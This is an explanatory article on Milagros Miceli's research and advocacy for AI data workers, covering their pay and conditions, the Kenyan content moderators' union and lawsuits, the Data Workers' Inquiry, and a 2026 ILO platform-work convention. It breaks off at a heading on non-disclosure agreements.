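# Milagros Miceli's advocacy for data workers' rights, unions and regulation

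## Who data workers are and how Miceli explains their conditions

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist who studies data work, the human labor of collecting, cleaning and labeling data, checking the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and moderating content. She leads research at the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, heads a group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and teaches at the Technical University of Berlin. She also runs the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. She publicly argues for better pay, workers' organizing, and laws that cover the far end of the AI supply chain (the companies, platforms and workers that produce an AI system).

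In an interview for the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data workers* (2024), Miceli recalled joining a research group six years earlier as its first sociologist among computer scientists. Her colleagues were building tools to reduce bias and explain models. She wanted to know who made the systems, and looked at data scientists first. She then noticed that much of the field ignored the people who label the data. Computer scientists who did discuss them tended to treat them as sources of bias who had to be restrained. Labor sociologists discussed their wages, but not how low wages affected the data. Miceli sees these problems as connected, and thinks workers with more room to deliberate would produce better data.

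The fieldwork behind her views covers four countries. In 2019 she studied two outsourcing companies (firms that employ data workers to serve technology companies), one in Buenos Aires and a much smaller one in Sofia. The Buenos Aires office had about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighborhoods, and the Sofia company worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, drew on 24 interviews, most of them from those two sites. She studied Venezuela with Julian Posada, then a doctoral student in Toronto. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, compared three online platforms there with the Argentine company, using 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents. In 2021 she ran a three-day workshop with fifteen data workers in Syria, which she describes in an essay, Miceli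 (2024), *“I hope this isn’t for weapons.” How Syrian data workers train AI*. Both outsourcing companies gave access only after the visiting researcher had signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the signer to talk about the clients. Data workers often sign such contracts too.

### The tasks and the two routes to them

Miceli and Posada classify data work by where it fits in building an AI system. Some workers create new data. One platform offered $2.50 for a photograph of an eyeglass prescription. At the Argentine company, which they call Alamo, workers photographed their own and their relatives' identity cards, then doctored the pictures to train a client's model to spot forgeries. The most common task is annotation, such as outlining each object in a street scene for a self-driving car or deciding whether a username is sexual. Other workers check an algorithm's output,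 by choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions or by reviewing posts that a model has flagged. Reviewing flagged posts is a form of content moderation, and Alamo's staff, who saw violent language and disturbing images while doing it, called it tough.

Occasionally a person stands in for the AI. Miceli and Posada saw this only once, in a task where workers chatted with a social media company's users using a prepared list of facts. The practice has continued since. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes a Kenyan worker, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then started a second job as the human behind AI sex bots.

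Client companies, the technology firms that order the work and use the result, can hire an outsourcing company or use a platform. An outsourcing company has offices, managers and team leaders. A platform has an interface and an algorithm, and splits the work into small tasks that people do at home, usually for a price per task. This is called microwork. It costs the client less per piece, but many AI companies prefer outsourcing companies because they expect better data from them.

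### How many there are

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The figure Miceli has used most often, 154 to 435 million, is a World Bank (2023) estimate of online gig workers of every kind, including freelance programmers and designers. She credited it to the World Bank as an estimate of data workers in her April 2024 essay, and again that July when she spoke to Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*. The low end of the range is the number of unique registered workers. The high end comes from a survey and includes people for whom gig work is a secondary or marginal activity.

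In their report *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, dated two days before the essay, Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) correctly describe the range as covering freelancers as well as microworkers, although their executive summary applies the World Bank's percentages to microwork alone. For microwork they give a much smaller number, about 16 million people worldwide as of 2021. That is roughly a tenth of the 163 million worker profiles that Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, estimated for all online labor platforms. Many people have profiles on several sites, and Kässi and colleagues estimated that only about 19 million of the 163 million profiles had ever obtained any work.

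A 2024 note in the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* series estimates that there are 156.4 million microworkers, nearly ten times the 16 million. The estimate is based on the 435 million and includes everyone who does some microwork, even filling in surveys or liking posts for money, and much of this work has nothing to do with AI. The 16 million is best taken as a rough 2021 figure for registered microworkers. It is too old to reflect the boom in chatbots, and it leaves out the staff of outsourcing companies, whom Kässi and colleagues did not try to count. Miceli's argument about conditions doesn't depend on the larger number, which is another reason not to use it.

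### One job, from client to annotator

In 2019 a Spanish company sent photographs of damaged cars to the outsourcing company in Sofia for labelling, along with a PDF of step-by-step instructions and software it had built for the task. Miceli and colleagues followed the job. The founder, code-named Eva, dealt with the client and made the final quality check. She believed the client was developing an app for drivers to report damage to insurers, but she was not certain. Ali, an annotator who acted as go-between, picked the team, translated Eva's briefing into Arabic and reviewed the pictures every day. Five annotators working from home chose the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. Ali did not know what the labels were for and had not asked, because the instructions contained all he needed.

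The client decided what counted as damage and how severe it was, and the software already contained the client's categories. When annotators at these companies were in doubt, they asked a reviewer, who passed the question to a manager and, if necessary, to the client, whose answer settled it. Managers at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects.

The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about sixty freelancers, whom it paid per picture or sometimes per annotation, depending on the project and its difficulty. Most of those the researchers interviewed were content with the money and the flexible hours, though many wanted steadier work. The company probably had limited room to pay generously, because outsourcing firms compete on speed and price. In Buenos Aires, one prospective client gave the same video-labeling job to several companies at once, planning to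 sign with the best team, and Alamo's quality analyst assumed the client would not pay for a second check of the labels.

Responsibility is hard to locate because nobody along the chain kept a record of who had decided what. Miceli and colleagues conclude that the chain's layers dilute accountability even when no one intends harm.

Not knowing what the work is for matters more in some jobs than in others. At the same Sofia company, Miceli met Fatma, a young refugee from Aleppo who was labeling satellite images and thought that the buildings and vehicles looked Syrian. Her manager said that the firm refused weapons work and that the client made autopilots for air transport, but the client's website also listed surveillance drones among the uses of its technology. In Miceli's 2024 essay, neither woman is certain what the images were for. Miceli is less careful in the later *How We Made Data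 Workers' Inquiry*, where she states as fact that refugees in Bulgaria labeled imagery for drones and swarm technologies. Her published evidence supports that possibility but does not establish what the client did with the images Fatma labeled.

Platforms have no equivalent of Eva or Ali. Workers get written instructions, often in a language they read poorly, and an algorithm compares their answers with the ones the client wants. Miceli and Posada found warnings in these instructions that workers who gave low-quality answers would be banned without pay. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who labeled hate speech, explained that a demand to kick Latinos out would not count as hateful under the client's criteria, and that the system would mark him wrong for disagreeing. He had no way to object. The platforms also decided which tasks Venezuelans could see, and paid workers only once they had accumulated between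 $5 and $12. Workers banned before then lost the money.

Many chains are longer still. In their European report, Miceli and colleagues describe workers who answer an advertisement on a job app, are hired through a second site, do the tasks on a third and are paid through a fourth. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of supply chains on three continents, documents the same layering of contractors and brokers in France and, to a lesser extent, in how Venezuelans are paid.

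### Why the conditions are poor

Miceli told Dachwitz that AI companies need people who are cheap and available around the clock, and that outsourcing supplies them. She dates this outsourcing model to Amazon Mechanical Turk, the microwork platform that opened in 2005, and points out that AI's rapid progress coincided with the growth of such platforms. She calls this a correlation, and it doesn't show much more than that, since computing power also grew enormously over the same years. But it is hard to dispute that companies could not have bought labels on this scale without a large workforce on call.

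Where unemployment is high, someone is always waiting to take the job, so an employer can treat any one worker as disposable. A project manager at Alamo told Miceli and Posada that if a candidate seemed able to find work elsewhere, the company preferred to hire someone else. Alamo presents this as a social mission, and several employees were proud of their desk jobs, but it also gives the company a workforce with few other options. In Venezuela, where inflation averaged about 3,000 percent in 2020, platform workers earned around $20 a week and said the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One of them, a diabetic, bought her insulin with the money and said she could not risk losing the account.

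Some economists read the same numbers as good news. The World Bank note finds that microworkers in poorer countries could earn more than the local minimum wage, although it adds that microwork is no permanent answer to unemployment. Miceli rejects the comparison with local wages. She and Adrienne Williams, a DAIR colleague, pointed out that US contractors earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT while Kenyans doing similar work for the same client earned less than $2. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) calls such wages unjust anywhere. Her point about dependence holds whichever comparison is used, because workers whose jobs pay far better than anything else nearby can't afford to lose them by complaining.

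Finally, each firm in the chain can deny responsibility for the harm. Miceli's example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which outsourced work to Sama in Kenya. Workers there who handled disturbing material said it had left them with lasting trauma. In Miceli's summary to the Weizenbaum Institute, Sama responded to demands for compensation by saying that the material was OpenAI's, and OpenAI said that it had hired Sama and did not know the workers.

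In July 2024 she told Dachwitz that wages were as low as $2 an hour in Kenya and $1.70 in Argentina. The second figure matches what the Argentine company Alamo paid in June 2019, when it was the legal minimum, so it was probably already five years old. She also said that most data workers are paid per task and have no labor rights, but Alamo's staff had regular salaries and benefits, which they had won by organizing. Her description fits platforms better than it fits Alamo, which suggests that workers' place in the supply chain doesn't completely determine their conditions.

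### Specialist "AI trainers"

Since 2025, recruiters have advertised heavily for "AI trainers" and "AI tutors", a different kind of data worker who has a degree in a subject such as physics or literature and corrects a chatbot's answers. If client companies now depend on scarce expertise, the argument that explains data workers' conditions by their disposability should be weaker.

So far it seems to hold up fairly well. Reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) collected more than 5,770 job postings that the platform Mindrift published in four months, under only 238 different titles. Recruits described waiting weeks or months in front of empty dashboards, with pay only for tasks they completed accurately. Mindrift answered that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that it needs a large pool of people to meet demand. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist and one of Miceli's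 co-authors on the European report, told the reporters that little had changed, because people with master's degrees and doctorates had been doing basic labeling for years. The survey in the European report is consistent with his account. Of 577 European microworkers surveyed in spring 2024, 37 percent had a bachelor's degree and 27 percent a master's, though all of them came from a single platform.

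Living in a rich country doesn't offer much protection either. AFP (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor helping to train Google's Gemini in the United States, dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Posada argues that gig-style terms are now spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

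Miceli's explanation that local unemployment makes workers replaceable needs adjusting, because it can't apply to a physicist in Germany, who is not in the position of a Venezuelan during hyperinflation. Recruiters seem to make her replaceable themselves, by signing up far more people than they have work for. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who trained new recruits for several platforms, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that recruiting costs these companies less than paying people for work. Specialists in a scarce field might still be able to bargain for more, but job postings can't show whether they do. Ordinary labeling also continues. In June 2025 Mindrift's sister platform was advertising for annotators in India and South Africa, which fits Miceli's statement a year earlier that the tasks may change but the need for the workers grows.

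## How her research supports organizing, and the Kenyan moderators' union

Miceli wants researchers to help data workers organize, preferably across borders. She made the case with Adrienne Williams and Timnit Gebru in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, published in Noema magazine in October 2022. Williams had driven for Amazon and organized there, and Gebru, DAIR's founder, had co-led Google's ethical AI team. The three addressed people who work on AI ethics, most of whom were then trying to remove bias from data or make models fairer and more transparent, and argued that stopping the exploitation of workers should come first.

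They also argue that cheap labor lets companies spread harmful systems quickly, so these systems would be less attractive to build if companies could no longer exploit workers. That depends on how much of a system's cost is data work, and they give no figures for this. A company that expects to earn a lot might pay more and carry on, which would be good for the workers but wouldn't slow the spread of harmful systems.

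The rest of the argument is about how people who can't afford to lose their jobs could push back. Williams and colleagues think contact between workplaces would help, because workers could borrow tactics that succeeded elsewhere. They suggest that data labelers in Argentina could learn from the content moderators who were unionizing in Kenya. Well-paid employees could also speak up for contractors, since companies are slower to punish people a competitor would quickly hire. Their example is Amazon, where two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, co-founded a climate group that led a walkout of corporate staff in 2019. The two say Amazon threatened to fire them after the walkout. It fired them months later, hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. Williams and colleagues see this as a sign that executives fear such alliances.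 The case also shows that well-paid employees can lose their jobs for forming them, although the US labor board found the firings illegal and Amazon settled.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

The essay also asked researchers to plan their studies with workers and to publish where workers would see the results. Miceli's team began doing this in 2023 and launched the Data Workers' Inquiry publicly in July 2024. The project is modeled on 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. Marx thought only the workers could fully describe their conditions, and that doing so would prepare them to act together. Researchers call this approach workers' inquiry.

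*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes the procedure. The team recruits data workers who are already involved in organizing in some way. In her account for the Data Workers' Inquiry, Miceli recalls that recruitment was slow at first, with doubts on both sides, until word spread and data workers began to contact the team. Recruits discuss the risks, sign a contract, and commit 50 to 70 hours over two or three months. They earn €35 an hour, the wage of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany and the most the team could afford. That is nearly twenty times the $2 an hour Miceli has quoted for data workers in Kenya.

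After some training in research methods, each worker (or small group) chooses a question and interviews or surveys colleagues about it. A member of Miceli's team advises them. The workers also control a budget for paying interviewees and hiring illustrators or translators. They choose the format too, and most have avoided academic prose. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for several platforms, scripted an animated film. Alexis Chávez wrote a report on Amazon Mechanical Turk's practice of paying workers in gift cards. The Weizenbaum Institute project lists that report among its Latin American inquiries.

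Before publication, lawyers in the worker's country check the piece for legal risks. The worker remains its author, under a pseudonym if necessary, and releases it under a license that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Journalists and teachers can then use a finished film or comic without asking its author to tell the story again, which helps because many workers have signed non-disclosure agreements or find interviews distressing. Twenty-five workers from ten countries had produced 21 pieces by 2025. The project has continued since, with an inquiry in August 2026 about Apple's contractors in Spain.

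Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated content for Meta, the owner of Facebook, through the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi. She began her inquiry with three co-workers, but they disagreed and split into separate projects. Hers became an illustrated booklet about migrant women at Sama. Their work visas tied them to the job, and some had experienced sexual violence. Ranta collected many interviews but struggled to turn them into a story. She found it traumatic to go back over them, and the team then brought in a therapist. She also discovered that a group of migrant workers had lost their jobs and were stuck in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the team set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get new passports and fly home.

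The fund is the most concrete result Miceli and colleagues report, and it is mutual aid rather than bargaining. Other inquiries have produced collective demands. Fuentes Anaya consulted fellow workers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups throughout her project, and together they turned their grievances into a joint statement. Miceli hoped from the start that participants would talk to each other and organize, but it is hard to tell from the project whether research causes organizing, because it recruits people who already organize. The evidence also comes from the team that runs the project, which acknowledges that non-disclosure agreements and weak organizing structures often kept participants from turning their findings into political action.

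### From Motaung's dismissal to a union vote

When Williams and colleagues recommended Kenya as an example in 2022, moderators there had already tried to organize once and failed. In 2019 Daniel Motaung and more than 100 colleagues, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, formed a group called the Alliance to negotiate over pay and mental health care. Sama dismissed Motaung, the group collapsed, and he left the country. A launch statement for the later union, Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Workers at Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT to register first African content moderators* (2023), blames company bosses for crushing the effort.

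Time magazine published an investigation of the Nairobi office in February 2022, and Sama posted a rebuttal two days later. In May, Motaung sued Meta and Sama over working conditions and alleged human trafficking. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya* tracks the case.

Sama laid off more than 200 moderators in Nairobi in January 2023 as it prepared to leave content moderation, and Meta moved the work to another outsourcing company, Majorel. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, the laid-off moderators were then blacklisted at Majorel. Forty-three of them sued at first, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. They alleged that the layoffs were retaliation for a petition about working conditions. The migrants among them risked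 having to leave Kenya before a court could hear them.

On May 1, 2023, moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT met in a Nairobi hotel and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Foxglove, a legal campaign group that supports the plaintiffs, was there, and its *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023) puts attendance at over 150. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reports 200 people from Sama and Majorel, who between them moderated in 14 African languages.

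Sama had stopped moderating content in March, so many of the people in the room probably no longer had an employer to bargain with. This made Majorel's staff important to the union, since their employer now had Meta's contract.

That October, Sama told BusinessLIVE, in *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights in union move* (2023), that it had "applauded the news of the formation of a content moderators union" and would happily engage with such a group. Sama had left the content moderation business seven months earlier, so this committed it to very little. Context's *Mental trauma*, which includes an interview with Motaung, reports that the union was making slow progress because moderators worried about being exposed as members and the founders were having difficulty registering it.

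### The lawsuits and the organizations since then

Meta argued that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it has no official presence there. It agreed to mediation with the laid-off moderators in August 2023, but the talks failed that October. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) covered the moderators' story around that time. A year later Meta lost on jurisdiction, as Musambi (2024) reported in *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*.

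The appeal court let the moderators bring their claims in Kenya, but it didn't decide whether those claims are right. In February 2026 the labor court postponed another ruling, which delayed the trial again, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. By then, more than three years had passed since the layoffs. Few workers can wait that long for wages or treatment, so the lawsuits are a poor substitute for a union that can negotiate while workers still have their jobs.

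Former moderators have kept suing. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a claim worth roughly $28 million in which one worker accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating staff and dismissing anyone who did not comply. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology in Africa, has called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing companies. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported these demands on November 17, when it was still unclear whether Meta could avoid responsibility for people it had never formally employed.

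Kenya's government wants more outsourcing jobs, and parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labor and human rights violations. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on working conditions, reports that 35 workers from the Africa Tech Workers movement challenged the bill in court.

The African Content Moderators Union is less well documented than the lawsuits. One of its founders still described himself as a member in 2024, but it is unclear whether the union ever completed its registration. As of October 2025, Sama had not recognized any independent body of workers or taken steps toward a collective agreement.

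The Data Labelers Association is another Nairobi organization. Its secretary general is Michael Geoffrey Asia, the Kenyan who worked as the human behind AI sex bots. 404 Media lists its aims as better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to draconian non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events so far, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members. In October it announced a webinar with the Planetary AI Lab, advertised in ISOC Live's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026). Those politics also concern Miceli's team, which asks in its methods paper how to keep workers' participation from becoming another form of exploitation.

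### Miceli's part in the Kenyan story

Miceli's connection to the union is through research and publicity. She has no documented role in the 2023 vote or the lawsuits, and she founded neither organization. Richard Mathenge, a former team leader at Sama who co-founded the union, made a documentary about it for the Data Workers' Inquiry. In *Data Workers Organizing*, he recounts planning the film at length with Miceli and her colleagues, one of whom, Adio Dinika, flew to Nairobi to help with the interviews. He hoped the film would inspire data workers elsewhere. Because it came out in 2024, a year after the vote, it could spread the idea of the union but not help start it.

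She has also taken part in joint events with Kenyan organizers, and in 2026 she published a report with Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association. She and her co-authors recommended the Kenyan moderators as an example to others in their Noema essay, which appeared more than six months before the vote. They were therefore referring to earlier efforts, presumably including Motaung's, and not to the union that followed.

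### What stands in the way

Platform workers rarely meet, and many don't know who else does the same tasks. Fuentes Anaya's online groups show that they can still find each other and agree on demands. But a joint statement puts less pressure on a platform than a strike, and a platform that can replace any worker within minutes has little reason to respond to one. Data workers also don't all see themselves as one group. Some Kenyan content moderators told Miceli's team that they were tech workers, whereas German moderators insisted that they were data workers because their decisions help to train AI. Some platform labelers distanced themselves from content moderators, who they thought had better legal protection.

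Retaliation is a danger even in countries with strong unions. In 2023 the outsourcing company Telus removed a content moderator in Germany from the job after the moderator spoke at the Bundestag, the German parliament. Three other Telus moderators, who reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts, later made a podcast for the Data Workers' Inquiry and named Telus and Meta in it despite strict non-disclosure agreements. They used pseudonyms, had a producer distort their voices, and spoke German so that nobody could recognize their accents in English. They had a works council and belonged to ver.di, an established German union, but they said ver.di had given them no legal protection. Miceli later read their demands aloud at a European Parliament hearing.

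In Kenya, an employer may be able to discourage organizing without dismissing anyone. Sama adopted a policy that promises workers the right to join a union and bargain collectively, but it offers them only fixed-term contracts. Between contracts, they wait "on the bench" without pay, hoping for a renewal. Workers told Fairwork that this made them afraid to organize, and one said that freedom of speech existed on paper but not in practice. Fairwork interviewed only 32 people. Sama had refused to let it visit the offices or survey the whole company, so Fairwork found them partly through unions and workers' groups, and the least satisfied workers may be overrepresented. Even so, the contracts alone are enough to explain why people would keep quiet. Sama has promised not to consider workers' past complaints when deciding on renewals, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether it was keeping that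 promise.

The hardest problem for Miceli's strategy is that a client company can take its contract elsewhere. Organizing can succeed inside a single outsourcing company, as it did at Alamo in Buenos Aires. The Nairobi moderators also shared an office and an employer, but Meta had somewhere else to send the work. More recently, Meta ended another contract with Sama, for work connected with its smart glasses. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, a petitioner in the earlier case, said in an April 2026 BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline that he believed Meta did not want workers to reveal that people sometimes review what the glasses record. This is his interpretation of Meta's motives, but if other data workers share it, they will conclude that speaking out can lead to everyone in an office losing their jobs.

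This is probably the best argument for organizing across companies and borders. A union at one outsourcing company loses its bargaining power when the client moves the contract elsewhere. A union with members at both Sama and Majorel could have followed Meta's work from one to the other. If the work moves abroad, moderators need allies there as well.

UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, set up an alliance of existing unions for this purpose in 2025. Weatherbed reports in *Content moderators are organizing against Big Tech* that contract workers for Meta, TikTok and Google were among those joining forces. Miceli thinks many data workers want unions of their own. The German podcast helps explain why, since its makers already belonged to a large union and felt it had let them down. But a new union has to register, raise money and find lawyers while its members are afraid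 to be seen, and the Kenyan founders had trouble registering theirs. Workers may not have to choose between the alliance and a union of their own, because the alliance also runs a project in Nairobi that helps workers start unions. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Africa Tech Workers Rising* says the project recruits and trains worker leaders to build them, and that its eventual goal is binding global standards for AI companies and their suppliers.

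## Her recommendations on pay, mental health and secrecy

In 2026 Miceli, Salim Wagner, Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association, Adio Dinika and Alex Hanna proposed five changes to a treaty on platform work that the International Labour Organization (ILO) was about to vote on. The ILO is the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards. In *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Wagner, Miceli et al., 2026), they asked the ILO to name mental health in the treaty's safety rules, limit non-disclosure agreements, and count training, waiting and preparation as time that platforms have to pay for. They also wanted a fuller human review when someone rejects a worker's task, and work histories that workers could take from one platform to another.

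The ILO's conference adopted the treaty, Convention No. 193, on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Of the five proposals, it seems to include only part of the one on human review. Its safety rules probably cover psychological harm, but they don't name it. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, quotes most of the treaty and explains it article by article. He is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and wrote a draft convention for an international union confederation. He tends to read unclear wording in workers' favor.

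According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the treaty applies to people who label data or moderate content through a platform, whether or not they are employees. The treaty defines a platform as an entity that uses automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate work, so an outsourcing company that employs moderators in an office may not meet that definition.

The treaty also doesn't bind any country yet. A country has to ratify it first, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency, and the law firm Garrigues says it enters into force twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications. It can't enter into force before mid-2027. As of early December 2026, no country appears to have ratified it. Unions in Mauritius met their labor minister on September 7 to ask for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a news item from BWI, an international federation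 of building workers' unions. Some countries that matter to the AI supply chain may take much longer to ratify. The United States, home to many client companies, voted against the treaty. Argentina abstained, according to Human Rights Watch, and so did India, according to the online magazine Bot Populi.

### What European workers reported

Some of the evidence behind the proposals comes from Miceli's 2024 report on European microworkers, which grew out of the European Microworkers Communication and Outreach Initiative (EnCOre). Miceli and colleagues surveyed 577 people in nine countries, held focus groups with 18 workers and did seven interviews. Three quarters of the survey respondents earned less than €50 a month from microwork, and the median was between €20 and €25. Only 17 percent relied on platforms as their main source of income.

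These monthly figures are a poor guide to hourly pay, because more than half of the respondents had done ten tasks or fewer in the previous month. The sample has problems too. Every respondent came from Prolific, which mainly serves academic researchers, and most described their last task there as a questionnaire or poll. Miceli and colleagues think they reached too many frequent users, because the places filled within hours. If so, the typical microworker probably earns even less. The interviews and focus groups included too few people to show how common any complaint is.

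The Left, a political group in the European Parliament, funded EnCOre, which also brought three workers to speak at the Parliament during negotiations over an EU law on platform work. The project was therefore partly a campaign, but it still published figures that its opponents could use, including those on why people do microwork.

### Paying for all of the time

Platform workers paid by the task told EnCOre that they studied long guidelines, searched for tasks and took qualification exams without pay, and that some tasks disappeared while they were still reading the instructions. Those in the Spanish focus groups put their average earnings at €7 to €9 an hour. If that counts only time on paid tasks, a worker on €9 who needs half an hour of preparation for every paid hour makes €6 an hour. According to the report, Spain's minimum wage at the time was €8.28 an hour.

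If preparation were paid, a client that wrote forty pages of instructions would have to pay people to read them, and might write fewer. Training and exams are fairly easy to charge to the platform that requires them. Waiting is harder to charge, because someone who waits for tasks on three sites at once could claim the same hour three times, and four in ten respondents had used platforms other than Prolific. A workable rule might count waiting only when a platform requires the worker to stay available.

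The treaty leaves all of this unsettled. According to De Stefano, Article 10 requires platforms to pay workers, in full and on time, whatever they are already owed under the law, a collective agreement or their contract. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider doing the same for the self-employed. A platform whose contract offers no pay for training could apparently continue not to pay for it. Article 11 will at least entitle workers to clear information about their pay and any deductions. EnCOre's participants had also wanted to know how long a task should take, so they could judge whether it was worth accepting.

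Employees with a contract and an hourly wage can have the same problem. Moderators at Telus in Germany told EnCOre that they earned €14.40 an hour before tax, with 15 percent more for night shifts. Those on fixed-rate contracts said that they worked up to 40 hours a week but were paid only for the 32 hours in their contract. For a 40-hour week, that comes to €11.52 an hour. The German minimum wage was €12 at the time, so anyone who worked more than 38.4 hours on these terms would have earned less than the minimum. The pay and hours are based on the workers' own accounts, from two focus groups that included six people from Telus.

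### Two objections about pay

When people defend $2 an hour as good local pay, Miceli asks why such rich clients do not pay more. Her complaint is about how the client and the worker divide the money, so it holds even if the job beats the local alternatives. But a client can respond to higher wages by buying less work or by moving the contract, as the Nairobi moderators found. An international wage floor would help, but the treaty does not set one for the self-employed.

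One member of the British focus group had worked on platforms in his home country in Africa before moving to Scotland to study. He had blamed the poor pay on Africa's place in the world economy, but then found that the platforms paid just as little in Britain, where living costs were higher. His is only one case, but it makes it harder to believe that platforms set their rates to be decent by local standards.

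Some companies do pay well for moderation. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of the job's effect on mental health, surveyed 19 content moderators in the United States. It reports that 58 percent of them earned at least $90,000 a year and that 42 percent worked directly for a major technology company. The group is tiny and unusual, but it supports Miceli's question by showing that the work does not have to be poorly paid.

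The other objection is that people choose microwork because it is flexible or brings in a little extra money. EnCOre's survey partly supports this. The most common main reason, given by 30 percent of respondents, was that they could choose their hours. Another 23 percent cited a low or irregular salary, and 25 percent said that they were unemployed or that their personal situation ruled out another job. About a third already had a permanent salaried job.

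Miceli and colleagues argue that people often need flexible hours because the rest of their working life involves long commutes, broken-up days or a wage that doesn't cover the bills. A focus group member in Spain said that the belief in free choice undermines efforts to improve conditions. The flexibility also has limits, since some workers got up at odd hours or stayed home at weekends to catch the best-paying tasks.

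The objection still seems right about some respondents, such as a student who wants €20 a month and can stop at any time, but it is a weak argument against the five proposals. Someone who chose the work freely still loses when a client refuses to pay for it, and every proposal except paid waiting time would leave workers free to choose their hours. A platform that had to pay people to wait would have a reason to limit how many could log in. A survey of Europeans on Prolific also can't show how freely a Venezuelan whose platform work pays for her insulin chooses to do it.

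### Mental health

At Telus, pay and psychological strain were closely linked. Moderators had to complete 85 percent of their tasks or risk lower pay or dismissal, and they said team leaders enforced this harshly. Some had no fixed salary and earned bonuses only when they beat their personal targets. Moderators fell behind when they took time to recover from a disturbing post. After a worker took his own life in 2022, Telus allowed moderators as much "well-being time" as they needed, but it kept the targets, which workers said still pushed them past their limits.

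Companies offered counseling, but participants said that the counselors often lacked professional training and didn't seem to put the workers' well-being first. They also described poor sleep and growing distrust of colleagues and of society in general. The works council at Telus in Essen, the elected body that represents the staff there, had four demands:

- more vacation for everyone, to relieve the mental stress
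- pay that reflects how taxing the work is
- professional mental health support, without fear that it will be reported to management
- recognition of moderation as skilled labor, so that workers can advance

The first two demands would cost Telus money. The third might cost much less, and counseling can't do much good if workers are afraid to speak honestly in it.

Salim Wagner and colleagues wanted the treaty to mention mental health explicitly and to address psychosocial risk factors, which are features of a job that can harm mental health, such as targets, shifts and isolation. They also wanted it to match the ILO's general safety treaty, Convention No. 155, whose definition of health includes both mental and physical elements. If the law treats a target as a possible hazard, an employer has to examine the target itself and can't just offer counseling to the people it harms.

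Article 4 of the adopted text requires governments to act to prevent accidents, diseases and "any other injuries" to platform workers' health that arise from the work. This is broad enough to include trauma, and De Stefano counts online content and constant surveillance among the risks. But because the treaty doesn't name mental health, a government can more easily choose to consider only the traffic risks to delivery riders.

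Article 5 lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. De Stefano thinks this should protect an online worker who stops looking at harmful content. The right may be hard to use, because a moderator's injury often builds up over months and a single post may not count as an imminent danger.

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes similar pressures elsewhere. It links moderators' mental health problems to traumatic material and to insufficient breaks under intensive monitoring, and notes that missed targets can lead to pay cuts or dismissal. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi's 2025 proposal on mental health care for data workers, which the African Content Moderators Union published.

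Higher pay does not remove moderators' exposure to distressing material. The American moderators in *I've Seen Enough* spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of the 19 had dealt with content involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. The study compared them with 26 technology support and data labeling workers, who saw far less of this material and had similar incomes. The moderators apparently got no premium for viewing it, although a comparison of 45 people could easily miss a moderate difference in income. The works council's demand for pay that reflects the strain would therefore be relevant even in well-paid jobs.

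### Non-disclosure agreements

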